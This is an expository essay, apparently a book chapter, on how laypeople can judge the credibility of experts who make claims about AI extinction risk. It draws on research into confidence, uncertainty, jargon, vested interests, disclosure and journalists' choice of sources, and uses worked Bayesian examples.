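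Sah and colleagues tested how much it matters whether people can check an adviser's accuracy. In their second experiment, 377 people, nearly all students, guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. They then saw an estimate from an adviser who they believed had seen the whole body. Confident advisers were around 95% sure of each answer and cautious ones around 30%. Half of each kind were right about all five photographs and half were wrong about all five. Some participants learned each time whether the adviser had been right, some never learned, and some could find out by giving up a ticket in a lottery for $100.

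The researchers measured how far people moved from their first guess towards the adviser's, where 0 means not at all and 1 means all the way:

| Could participants see whether the adviser was right? | Confident adviser | Cautious adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, for free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Only by paying | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| No | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The difference in the first row was not statistically significant, but the other two were. Without feedback, advisers who were always wrong had as much influence as those who were always right. With free feedback, accurate advisers had far more influence than inaccurate ones, and confidence could backfire. On a five-point credibility scale, participants rated advisers who were confident and wrong at 2.39, and those who were cautious and wrong at 2.98.

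An adviser's confidence also discouraged people from checking. Among those who could pay for feedback, 53% of those with a cautious adviser did so at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one.

Extinction forecasts resemble the bottom row, because nobody can tell the listener whether they are right. Claims about what AI will soon be able to do are closer to the middle row. A listener could check whether a speaker's predictions from two years ago came true, but that takes some effort, and a confident speaker may make it seem unnecessary.

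Being exposed as overconfident does not always hurt a speaker either. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) asked 444 people online to choose one of two men as a partner for a task with a cash prize. Both men had supposedly completed a practice round. Half of the participants read what each man said about his own performance, and the confident one said he had beaten the vast majority of people. The other half watched videos of about 30 seconds in which the men spoke only about their backgrounds. The confident man stretched his arms over the neighbouring chairs and spoke in a sure voice, while the cautious one looked down and spoke softly. All the participants then learned that both men had scored below average.

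Before the scores came out, 68% of the readers and 69% of the viewers chose the confident man. Afterwards, only 40% of the readers still chose him, compared with 67% of the viewers. Tenney and colleagues found the same pattern with a different task and with women as the candidates. They think this happens because people can't hold a candidate accountable for posture. When they clearly linked a candidate's confident manner to a claim that the results contradicted, that confidence did count against the candidate.

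Listeners can check a podcast guest's prediction that AI will do all office work by the end of 2027. A guest who instead leans back and says that people have no idea what is coming probably keeps the benefit of seeming sure whatever happens. Media training can teach this confident manner, so it is about the easiest cue to fake and the hardest to punish.

Some evidence suggests that the confidence heuristic does not apply to everyone. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025), people who did badly on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, took high confidence as a sign of expertise. Those who did well tended to see it as a sign of incompetence, unless an expert could reasonably be certain in that situation. Advisers who made several predictions also seemed more expert if their confidence varied from one to the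 next. This variation seems a better cue than confidence alone, because someone who knows a subject should be surer about some parts of it than others. An AI researcher might be nearly certain that models will keep getting better at programming and very unsure what that means for human survival. But a self-promoter who knew about the finding could vary their stated confidence on purpose.

In *Leadership & overconfidence*, Moore and Bazerman (2023) describe a confidence "arms race" in politics, in which each candidate has a reason to appear surer than their rivals. Guests competing for airtime may face the same pressure. If so, viewers can infer less about guests' knowledge from their confidence than they could if the guests were not competing.

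### Admitted uncertainty

Whether experts lose listeners by admitting doubt seems to depend on how they express it. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) ran 11 studies in which 4,806 people received advice before forecasting an uncertain event. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not mind those who gave a range of outcomes, a numerical probability or a judgement that one event was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* mentions one exception, that people did not like it when a confident-seeming adviser added "probably".

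The same researchers also tested whether people act on advice, not just whether they like the adviser. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is…* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 preregistered studies, most of them about sport, with 17,615 participants. For example, participants might predict the total points in an American football game, see a statistical model's best guess of 45, and then choose which number to submit for a bonus. Half of them also saw the model's estimate of a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60. In 11 of the 12 studies, people were more likely to follow advice that included such an interval, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

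This conflicts with some earlier work. Gaertig and Simmons cite research by Radzevick and Moore, which found that people were more likely to choose advisers who gave more precise estimates. They also cite experiments on climate projections in which giving a 90% interval increased trust. Their own studies are better evidence because they are large and preregistered. But only two of the 12 used a human adviser, and people may be more forgiving of a statistical model that gives a range than of a professor who does. Also, the advisers in the comparison group left out the range without claiming to be certain.

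The interval helped whether the advice was good or bad, which is worrying for laypeople. A range is a useful sign of knowledge only if the speaker has some basis for it, and anybody can make one up. "Between 5% and 20%" sounds more considered than "I don't know", though "I don't know" might be the more honest answer about extinction from AI. If the sports results carry over, an expert who gives that answer will lose credibility to a less careful one who gives numbers.

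Admitting past mistakes may also hurt experts' credibility less than they fear. *No harm in being self-corrective* asked people to rate a fictional researcher on the Muenster inventory, and found that researchers seem more trustworthy when they criticise their own work and say how they intend to improve. A real admission takes more than a tone of voice because it names a mistake that others can look up, but speakers can still fake candour by confessing to something trivial.

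### Technical language and obscurity

Technical terms can make a poor explanation sound better. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Skolnick Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, followed by explanations that were either good or only restated the finding. To half of the explanations, the researchers added a phrase about brain scans or brain regions that had no bearing on the logic.

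People with no training in neuroscience rated explanations on a scale from −3 to +3. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised their average rating of the bad explanations from −0.73 to 0.16, but barely changed their average rating of the good ones, which went from 0.86 to 0.90. Students who had taken a neuroscience course were also influenced by it, but experts were not.

Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues reproduced the effect of irrelevant neuroscience in 2015. A related and more famous claim, that a picture of a brain makes a science article more convincing, did not hold up. David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that effect in 2008, but Robert Michael and colleagues repeated the test in 2013, in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people, and found little or no effect. People seem to be swayed more by scientific-sounding words than by scientific-looking pictures.

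Difficult language can also make a speaker look worse. The psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer found in 2006 that readers judged writers who used needlessly long words to be less intelligent. His result may differ from Weisberg's because her added phrases were easy to read and seemed to supply a cause, while the long words only made the text harder to read.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber suggested that a listener's existing opinion of the speaker also matters. In *The Guru Effect* (2010), he asks why readers admire obscure thinkers when obscurity is normally a fault. If you trust a writer and cannot understand a passage, you may assume that it contains something important and work to find it. You credit the writer with any meaning you find, and if you find none, you may decide the thought was too deep for you. Either way, your opinion of the writer goes up, and you will make the same effort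 with the next passage. Admirers also strengthen each other's impression, since each takes the others' respect as a sign that there is something to understand.

Sperber's account is an argument rather than an experiment. Some difficult writers really are profound, and their readers would go through the same steps, so a layperson cannot use the feeling of depth to tell whether a writer is profound. The account does predict that obscurity should help people with a reputation more than unknown people, who get less patience from readers.

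In the AI debate, a speaker's vocabulary is some evidence of what they have read. Most of the AI specialists in Field's survey knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, so someone who can explain the idea has probably read some of the safety literature. But knowing a term does not make a speaker right about extinction, and anyone can learn a dozen such terms in a weekend or have a chatbot write a fluent script. Keeping this up in conversation with a specialist who asks follow-up questions, as Collins did with the physicists, would be much harder. An interviewer who does not know the field cannot test a guest this way.

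### Self-praise

Speakers can also tell the audience how good they are. The confident man's statement in Tenney and colleagues' experiment was also a boast. Before readers knew his score, they rated him much more desirable as a partner than the cautious man, by 0.90 standard deviations. After learning that both had done badly, they preferred the cautious man by 0.29. Boasting seems to help a speaker unless someone checks the claim, which is fairly unlikely when the claim is about the distant future.

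However, the cautious man had said he probably scored below average, so the comparison may exaggerate the benefits of boasting. Boasting seems to help less in conversation. In *Self-Promotion Is Not Ingratiating* (1986), Debra Godfrey, Edward Jones and Charles Lord asked some students to seem likeable to a partner they had just met, and others to seem competent. The students who tried to be liked succeeded, but those who tried to seem competent did not, and their partners liked them less.

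Disguising a boast does not seem to help. In a 2018 paper, Ovul Sezer, Francesca Gino and Michael Norton studied "humblebragging", which is boasting in the form of a complaint or a show of modesty. People liked humblebraggers less than open boasters and thought them less competent, largely because they seemed insincere.

This may matter for AI because a company leader who says "I am frightened by how powerful our new model is" has both given a warning and praised a product. Some listeners will take that as a humblebrag and discount it. They might be right about the motive and still be wrong to ignore the warning, since a person can sincerely fear something and also benefit from talking about it. The experiments on humblebragging do not settle how audiences hear such statements, but it would be easy to test.

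Praise works better when it comes from someone else. In a 2006 study, Jeffrey Pfeffer, Christina Fong, Robert Cialdini and Rebecca Portnoy asked people to imagine negotiating with a successful author. Participants thought better of the author, and especially liked him more, when an agent described his success than when he made the same claims himself, even though an agent works for the author and gains from his success.

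A host who introduces a guest on a news programme or podcast as "one of the world's leading experts on AI" makes the boast on the guest's behalf, often in words that the guest or a publicist supplied. A listener who is on guard against bragging will not notice any. Because a skilled self-promoter need not boast and a real expert may, self-praise is a poor cue for telling them apart.

### Agreement with the listener's values

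People interpret a speaker's credentials according to what they already believe. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman (2011) surveyed about 1,500 American adults and sorted them by their values. The groups included "hierarchical individualists", who respect traditional ranks and dislike regulation, and "egalitarian communitarians", who favour equality and collective action.

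Participants imagined that a friend was thinking of reading a book on climate change and wanted to know whether its author was a real expert. They saw a photograph of the author, a fictional scientist with a doctorate from Harvard, a post at MIT and membership of the National Academy of Sciences, and read an excerpt from the book. Some read that human activity was causing dangerous warming, and others read that the evidence was too weak to conclude this.

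When the scientist warned of danger, 88% of egalitarian communitarians agreed he was a "trustworthy and knowledgeable expert", but only 23% of hierarchical individualists did. When he said the evidence was weak, the pattern reversed. The researchers found similar splits over nuclear waste and carrying concealed handguns. The résumé was the same each time, so the scientist's position changed how people judged his credentials.

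Hovland and Weiss found a milder version of this in 1951. Students who already agreed with an article thought its conclusion justified in 71.7% of cases when it came from a trusted source and 51.2% when it came from a distrusted one. For students who did not already agree, the figures were 50.0% and 36.7%. Prior agreement made about as much difference as the source's trustworthiness.

Kahan and his colleagues thought that people were protecting their standing in a group that shares their values. A more flattering explanation is that it can be rational to doubt an expert who says something you have good reason to think false. Suppose a listener is 90% sure of a claim. Judging by a speaker's résumé, there is an 80% chance that he is a real expert, who would be right nine times out of ten, and a 20% chance that he is guessing. If he affirms the claim, the listener should raise the chance that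 he is an expert to 87%. If he denies it, the listener should lower it to 59%. An unbiased listener can therefore form very different opinions of two speakers with the same résumé.

The experiment cannot easily separate these two explanations, but the second justifies only those listeners whose original belief had a good basis. If the listener in the example had been 50% sure of the claim, the speaker's answer would not have changed the probability that the speaker was an expert. Most laypeople have little evidence of their own about whether AI could cause human extinction, so they should be close to 50%. Someone who hears LeCun and Bengio for the first time and decides that the one who shares their hunch is the expert has learned almost nothing about either man's expertise.

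It is unclear whether AI audiences split as sharply as Kahan's did. By 2011, climate change had been a partisan issue in the United States for years, and people knew their own side's position. AI risk has not divided people along such clear lines, since some conservatives and some progressives fear the technology. That could change if the parties take firm positions. In the meantime, a self-promoter can easily use agreement to seem credible by finding out what an audience already fears or hopes and repeating it while citing a credential.

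### What people say they rely on

People describe their own habits in more flattering terms. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) is a poll that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC conducted with USAFacts, a nonprofit that publishes government data. It covered 1,036 American adults between July 29 and August 10, 2026, with a margin of error of 4.1 percentage points. Respondents said how likely they were to consider information factual if it had various characteristics, including these:

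| Characteristic of the information | Extremely or very likely | Moderately likely | Not too or not at all likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on data | 60% | 29% | 10% |
| Verified by scientists | 49% | 35% | 16% |
| Verified by an academic institution | 39% | 41% | 18% |
| From a nonpartisan source | 39% | 41% | 19% |
| Verified by a business | 13% | 44% | 42% |
| From someone they agree with politically | 12% | 50% | 37% |
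| Verified by an AI bot or agent | 9% | 24% | 66% |

Another 50% said that political agreement made them moderately likely to consider something factual, so the 12% figure is less reassuring than it looks next to Kahan's result. People may also rely on political agreement without knowing it. Almost everyone in Kahan's experiment would have said that they were judging whether someone was a good scientist, not whether he agreed with them.

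Sah and colleagues found a gap of this kind between participants' ratings and their behaviour. When participants had to pay for feedback, they did not rate confident advisers as significantly more credible than cautious ones, but they still moved further towards the confident advisers' estimates. A researcher who only surveyed these participants would have concluded that confidence did not affect them.

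AP-NORC asked about information in general, not about speakers, so its poll measured something slightly different from the experiments. Respondents could not say whether they trusted people who sounded sure or used technical terms. Even taken at face value, the most popular answers are of limited help in judging extinction forecasts, which go beyond the data and divide eminent scientists. The share of respondents who said verification by scientists made them extremely or very likely to consider something factual also fell, from 63% in 2020 to 49% in 2026.

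In the same poll, 71% said it was extremely or very important that information they consider factual explains how it was gathered, compared with 63% for presenting more than one viewpoint and 56% for leaving out opinions. A self-promoter finds such an explanation harder to fake than a confident voice, because other people can examine a published method. Critics caught the Forecasting Research Institute's mistaken claim about a 23% chance of rapid AI progress because they could read the question it had asked. Most laypeople would never have compared the wording of the claim with that of the question themselves, but they can benefit when a speaker lets others do so.

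## How far to discount a speaker who stands to gain

Listeners who cannot judge how much a speaker knows can often see what the speaker stands to gain. Almost everyone who talks publicly about AI risk has something to gain or lose from being believed, such as a share price, a grant, book sales or a reputation. Goldman thought it fair to trust such a speaker less than a rival who has no stake, but he gave no rule for how much less. Listeners who discount too little will believe a lot of self-promotion, but if they discount too much, they will ignore most of the people who have worked on the technology.

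### How much the public already discounts

Americans consider AI scientists nearly as competent as other scientists but a good deal less trustworthy. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, put the same 13 statements about AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general to national samples of between 1,500 and 1,750 adults. These are some of the average ratings out of 5, where a higher number is more favourable:

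| | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unbiased in their own area | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

The gap between AI scientists and scientists in general is more than twice as large for trustworthiness as for competence. Ratings of AI scientists are also less partisan than one might expect from Kahan's climate experiment. Across all 13 statements, liberals rated AI scientists 0.28 points higher than conservatives did in 2025. The partisan gap was 0.85 points for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists.

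These ratings are an imperfect guide to how people respond to a warning, though. AI scientists scored lowest on unintended consequences, and someone who thinks these scientists are causing harm by accident already agrees with much of what the worried scientists say. "AI scientist" also covers both a university researcher and a company employee with shares.

The public has little trust in the leaders of technology companies. *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026) reports a Pew survey from November 2026 in which 33% of American adults had confidence in these leaders to act in the public's best interests. *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026) puts elected officials at 32%, business leaders at 38%, journalists at 52% and the military at 75%. The margin of error for the tech leaders' figure was 2.6 points, so they and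 elected officials roughly tied for last place, and Ludwig is not quite right to describe confidence in tech leaders as lower than for the other groups in the survey.

A CNBC and Generation Lab poll asked 18- to 34-year-olds whether they trusted nine named leaders to act responsibly on AI. According to TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026), 35% trusted Microsoft's Satya Nadella, the highest share for any of the nine, while 31% trusted OpenAI's Sam Altman, 24% Anthropic's Dario Amodei and 19% Palantir's Alex Karp. Amodei has warned about the dangers of AI more than most chief executives, though this does not seem to have won him much trust from this group. But the shares who trusted and distrusted Nadella add up to 100%, as do Karp's, so respondents apparently could not say they had never heard of someone, and some of the distrust may just be unfamiliarity.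 Common Dreams (2026) quotes Amodei's own explanation, that Americans suspect technology companies of "cooking up some new way to screw them over".

The ranking also depends on the question. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* asked Americans whom they trusted to use AI responsibly. AI companies had a net score (the share who trust them minus the share who do not) of −14, better than the −22 for news organisations. In Pew's survey, however, journalists came well ahead of tech leaders. In Britain, most people have a negative opinion of AI firms, but YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* finds that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular.

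All of these questions measure general suspicion. A person can think an executive is selfish and still believe him when he says his product is dangerous, much as a smoker might believe a tobacco company that admitted cigarettes cause cancer.

### What the discount should be

How much a claim should move a listener depends on how often the speaker would make it if it were false. The rule is easiest to state in odds, where a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9:

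posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the listener's odds before hearing the speaker, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger from AI is real. A candid expert would warn about it 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it were not, so the likelihood ratio of her warning is 4. The odds go from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%. The table compares her with two other speakers, using invented numbers:

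| Speaker | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Listener's belief after a warning | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid expert | 80% | 20% | 4 | 31% | 3% |
| Habitual warner | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 11% | 5% |
| Reluctant warner | 30% | 2% | 15 | 63% | 7% |

A reluctant warner stands to lose something by speaking, perhaps a job or a friendship, so he rarely warns without cause. A listener learns little from his silence, because he usually keeps quiet even when the danger is real. A habitual warner speaks up even when there is little danger, so a listener learns more from his silence than from his warnings.

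In the formula, a vested interest matters only if it changes how often someone would make a false claim, and other things can change that too. The habitual warner's warning barely moves the listener, whether he is a salesman or a sincere pessimist with nothing to sell. Someone with a large financial stake can still be informative if he would lose more from a false claim than he would gain.

The rule also applies to reassurance. Suppose a chief executive would call his product safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 85% of the time if it were dangerous. When he says it is safe, a listener who had put the chance of danger at 10% should lower it to about 9%.

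Distrust should normally move the likelihood ratio towards 1, where the listener ignores what the speaker says. Some people go further and treat a company's warning as a sign that there is no danger. That makes sense only if the company is more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is, which would be odd behavior.

Real audiences may change their estimates more than the rule allows. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard University. The median estimate of the chance of existential risk from advanced AI, if developers proceed unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. That is a change in odds from 1:1 to 7:3, equivalent to updating on evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3.

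Whether listeners changed their views too much depends on what persuaded them. Someone who gives talks about extinction would probably have given this one whether or not the danger is real, so the speaker's conviction should count for little. Good arguments can count for more, but novices are bad at judging them. People who already knew the subject changed their views less, which would be reasonable if they had already taken the same arguments into account, but it could also be that newcomers are easier to persuade.

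### Ten people repeating one source

Warnings in public debate are rarely independent, because later speakers have usually read or listened to earlier ones. Goldman's argument about followers implies that if nine commentators would repeat a candid expert's warning whether or not the danger is real, their repetition adds no evidence. Hearing all ten raises the listener's estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 10% to 31%, the same as hearing the expert alone.

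The result changes only a little if we accept Coady's objection that followers can add something by choosing their leader well. Suppose each commentator repeats a true warning 90% of the time and a false one 85% of the time. Together, the nine multiply the listener's odds that the warning is true by (0.90 ÷ 0.85)⁹, or about 1.7, which brings her confidence to 43%. One more expert who had done her own investigation would have brought it to 64%.

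Readers may not notice when two reports share a source. TechSpot and Euronews both covered the CNBC poll of 1,088 young people, but TechSpot gave the percentage who trusted each leader. Three days later, Lahiri (2026), in *AI has failed to win people's trust*, wrote for Euronews that 65% distrusted Nadella and 81% distrusted Karp. A reader who saw both articles might have thought a second poll had confirmed the first. Likewise, a dozen articles that quote "AI researchers" on the chance of extinction may all rely on the survey by Grace and colleagues.

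### Why people disagree about the numbers for AI

The formula is uncontroversial, but people disagree sharply about what to put into it. When the head of an AI company says that AI could kill everyone, some listeners think the speaker is warning them reluctantly. Companies do not usually say that their product might be lethal, since this invites new laws, frightens buyers and gives future plaintiffs something to quote. Other listeners think the speaker gives such warnings routinely, because a machine that could end the world must be very powerful, and that appeals to investors. Strict rules can also benefit a large company if its smaller rivals cannot afford to comply.

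Both accounts are plausible. A listener who thinks the speaker is equally likely to be either type should average the rates at which the two types warn. With the numbers in the table, the average is 60% if the danger is real and 41% if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.5, which raises the listener's belief in the danger from 10% to only 14%. Averaging the beliefs for the two types, 63% and 11%, would give about 37%, which is much too high.

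Habitual warners produce most of the warnings, so once this speaker has given one, the chance that he is the reluctant type falls from 50% to about 6%. People who warn for effect therefore reduce the credibility of those who lose something by warning, and a sincere speaker has good reason to resent them.

Investors faced this problem when Anthropic, which says that AI could be catastrophic and also builds some of the most capable systems in the world, went public in November 2026. It sold shares worth about $81 billion, and the market valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day of trading, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). With that much money at stake, it would be naive to ignore what Anthropic gains when people believe its models are powerful, but the company also has more to lose from a law that restricts them.

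The risk warnings in a prospectus are usually weak evidence of what the company believes. American law requires a company selling shares to describe the main risks to investors, and lawyers tend to include remote ones because an omission can lead to a lawsuit. A company would print most of these warnings whether or not it believed them, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. The factual statements in the same document deserve more weight, since a false one can be very expensive for the company.

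Statements people made when they had different interests are better evidence. Amodei co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper on how AI systems could cause accidents, about five years before Anthropic existed. The share offering can't explain his work on that paper, although a career in AI safety might. LeCun dismissed fears of extinction while he worked at Meta and still does now that he runs AMI Labs. Each man kept his view after changing jobs, which suggests that his current employer did not produce it. Keeping a view does not suggest that it is correct, and these two views can't both be right.

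Critics of the companies also have interests. Authors on both sides sell more books when the debate is more heated, and campaigners need donors and attention. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling it "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The statement got far more coverage than it would have in an ordinary week. The timing was sensible for a campaign and has no bearing on whether the statement is true. But a listener who discounts Amodei's claims because he owns shares should, to be consistent, also discount his opponents' claims somewhat, and that discount is no easier to quantify.

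### Statements against interest

One way to avoid the dispute is to look for people who lose by speaking. American courts normally exclude hearsay, but they make an exception for some statements so damaging to the speaker's own interests that a reasonable person would have made them only if he believed them. Similarly, among the drug studies that Goldman cited, those with company sponsors rarely reached unfavourable conclusions, so a sponsored study that does deserves attention.

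Geoffrey Hinton is the usual example in AI. He left Google in May 2023, after a decade there, and told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work. He said he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without having to consider how this affected Google, and that Google had acted very responsibly. His admirers argue that nobody would give up such a position and disparage his own achievements without meaning it.

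Hinton made a real sacrifice by leaving Google, but a smaller one than it sounds. He was 75 and already wealthy, and he gave his age as another reason for leaving. His warnings also made him much more famous than his research had. A 30-year-old engineer who gave up unvested shares to say the same thing would sacrifice more and get less airtime.

Even a very large sacrifice mainly proves sincerity, and a little algebra shows how far this gets the listener. Let b₁ be the chance that an expert comes to believe in the danger if it is real, and b₀ the chance that he comes to believe in it if it is not. Suppose he warns only when he believes it, and that he then has the courage to speak with probability w. The likelihood ratio of his warning is:

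(b₁ × w) ÷ (b₀ × w) = b₁ ÷ b₀

The speaker's courage cancels out of the likelihood ratio. The more a speaker stands to lose by warning, the smaller w becomes, because fewer people warn without believing it. Once those people are gone, the warning is only as good as the expert's judgement. If experts like Hinton would believe in the danger 60% of the time if it were real and 30% of the time if it were not, a sincere warning has a ratio of 2 and raises the listener's estimate of the danger from 10% to 18%. To reach the reluctant warner's ratio of 15, the 30% would have to be 4%. Distinguished researchers disagree so much about extinction that it is hard to believe any of them has such a low rate of false alarms.

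Even when insiders are reluctant to warn, the news that one has done so can be weak evidence of danger. Suppose a company has 100 employees who decide independently whether to speak out, and each has a 2% chance of doing so if there is no danger and a 30% chance if there is. At least one will almost certainly warn if the danger is real, but there is an 87% chance that at least one will even if it is not. Hearing that "an insider has warned" should therefore raise a listener's estimate of the probability of danger only from 10% to about 11%. The number of insiders who warn is much more informative, because about 30 would do so if the danger were real and about two if it were not. News stories about one engineer who speaks out usually omit how many colleagues stayed, and why.

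### Telling listeners about the interest

People can't discount a speaker's claims for an interest they don't know about, so the usual remedy is disclosure. Most experiments on disclosure concern medicine, and none of those below used speakers talking about AI.

Disclosing financial conflicts of interest lowers trust. Lacasse and Leo (2011), in *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility*, had hospital clinicians read about a fictional antidepressant trial. Some were randomly assigned a version in which the lead researcher had several financial conflicts, and others a version in which he had none. The first group rated the study's credibility 31% lower. Their odds of recommending the drug were about a sixth of the other group's, although the sample was too small to estimate this figure precisely.

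A speaker's financial interest doesn't always change what people do. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* describes earlier experiments in which disclosing industry funding reduced trust in researchers, and larger potential conflicts reduced it further. But people did not seem substantially less likely to enrol in a clinical trial whose researchers had such conflicts. Sah and colleagues found a similar gap between how people rated confident advisers and how far they followed their advice.

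An accusation about motives can do more damage than one about competence. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* found that participants changed their attitude to a scientific claim after reading that the scientist had a conflict of interest, but not after reading attacks on the scientist's education or sloppy work. This is strange, because sloppy work bears directly on whether a claim is true. Another study, by Wolters and colleagues, found that the quality of a researcher's methods mattered much more than the source of funding, so the question is still open. If the first result holds for AI, critics will be more persuasive when they point to a speaker's conflict of interest than to his mistakes, and they will usually be able to find one.

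People can trust scientists in general while doubting them where the incentive to hide something is strongest. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* reports a 2023 survey in which 84% of Americans were at least somewhat confident that scientists provide trustworthy information about their own area, yet 70% expected scientists not to publish a finding that ran against the interests of the organisation behind the study. In AI, that incentive would be strongest when a company tests the safety of its own models.

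A personal stake can even increase trust in a speaker. *When research is me-search* found that laypeople trusted a fictional researcher somewhat more, by 0.33 standard deviations, if she disclosed that her research topic affected her personally. The disclosure did not make them significantly more inclined to believe her future findings. An AI researcher who talks about fearing for his children may gain trust in the same way, although being a worried parent does not make him better at forecasting.

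In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, participants guessed the value of coins in a jar they saw only from a distance, with advice from people who had examined it closely. Some advisers were paid more if the participant's guess was accurate, and others if it was high. Advisers paid for high guesses suggested about $20 on average when their incentive was secret and about $24 when it was disclosed. Participants discounted the advice after disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their average guess rose from about $17 to about $18.

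Cain and his colleagues thought that advisers exaggerated more after disclosing a conflict of interest partly because they expected their advice to be discounted and partly because disclosure made exaggeration feel fair. A guest who begins an interview with "of course, I run an AI company, so I'm biased" may feel similarly free to exaggerate. The listener then has to correct for both the original bias and any exaggeration added after disclosure, without knowing the size of either. Audiences of paid online creators face the same difficulty.

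### Claims that outsiders can check

When other people can check a claim, the speaker's motive matters much less. OpenAI sells access to its models, so it had a strong incentive to exaggerate their mathematical ability in 2026. Anyone who dismissed its announcements for that reason would have been wrong about some of the most important mathematics of the year.

In October OpenAI released an AI-written proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A computer had checked the proof, and a committee of five outside experts accepted it the following month. OpenAI also published a faster method for multiplying very large matrices, or grids of numbers, and outside researchers have since proved the result independently. In November the company proved that no method can do fundamentally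 better, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

A company's motive stops mattering once software has checked its proof, because the software applies the same rules whoever wrote it. Suppose a listener gives a 10% chance that the proof is right, and that the software would accept a correct proof almost every time and a wrong one once in 1,000. A correct proof is then about 1,000 times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one (the likelihood ratio). If the software accepts the proof, the listener's belief should rise from 10% to about 99%.

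Software can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to judge whether that statement means what the announcement claims and who deserves credit for the result. The Yang–Mills committee accepted the result but objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it, according to *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). So the announcement was correct about the mathematics but gave the company too much credit. Many listeners assume that a speaker who inflates his own role must also be wrong about the facts.

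Anyone with a subscription can test whether a released model does what its maker promised, but few claims about AI risk are that easy to check. Only people the company lets in, such as outside assessors, can check a claim about an unreleased model or about what happened in an internal safety test. Nobody can yet check a claim that people will keep control of systems far more capable than themselves.

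A company's record of accurate announcements about theorems mostly shows that it tells the truth where a falsehood would soon be discovered. Such a record gives a listener good reason to believe OpenAI's next machine-checked proof, but very little reason to believe its warnings or reassurances about human extinction.

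## How journalists choose whom to quote

Most laypeople hear from AI experts through the news, where journalists choose the speakers. This could help the audience a great deal, because a reporter, unlike a viewer, can ask ten researchers about a claim. But reporters also choose sources for reasons that have little to do with knowledge, such as who is available to comment.

### From the assignment to the interview

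Suppose an AI company announces that its new model is too dangerous to release, and a reporter has five hours to write 600 words about it. The company has already supplied the central claim and a quotation from its chief executive. The reporter still needs someone to explain what the announcement means. Hundreds of researchers might be able to, but the reporter has a list of perhaps a dozen who have helped before.

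Jon Kåre Time gives the example of a journalist working alone on a Sunday who has to write about new dietary guidelines and calls a familiar source. According to research he reviews, journalists look for people who are nearby, available at short notice, good at explaining and willing to give a clear opinion. One of the most important factors is whether other journalists have already used the same person. However, the communication researcher Melanie Leidecker-Sandmann found that during the COVID-19 pandemic, German reporters tended to choose scientists with a lot of relevant expertise, though earlier studies had often found only a weak link between scientific expertise and media appearances.

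In interviews for the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019), British technology journalists said they return to the same sources because finding a new one takes time and the person may say nothing usable. One journalist said that broadcasters in particular find somebody with "a plausible manner" and then "stick to them for maybe too long". Some admitted reusing quotations from press releases and other outlets' articles. A reader who sees the same professor quoted in five newspapers may therefore think that five newsrooms judged her the best person to ask, even if four of them copied the quotation from the fifth.

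Deadlines also favour experts who will comment quickly. A careful academic may want a day to read the company's technical report, but the story will be out by then, so the reporter will quote someone willing to comment without reading it. The interview can also push a source towards firm predictions. Time cites a study of Danish pandemic coverage in which Blom and colleagues describe a "speculative tango", where the journalist and the expert can either restrain each other or encourage each other to go further than the evidence allows.

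The Danish political scientist Erik Albæk found that journalists may use experts to support conclusions they have already reached, because the norms of objectivity discourage them from stating those conclusions themselves. If the first expert does not support their conclusion, they can call another.

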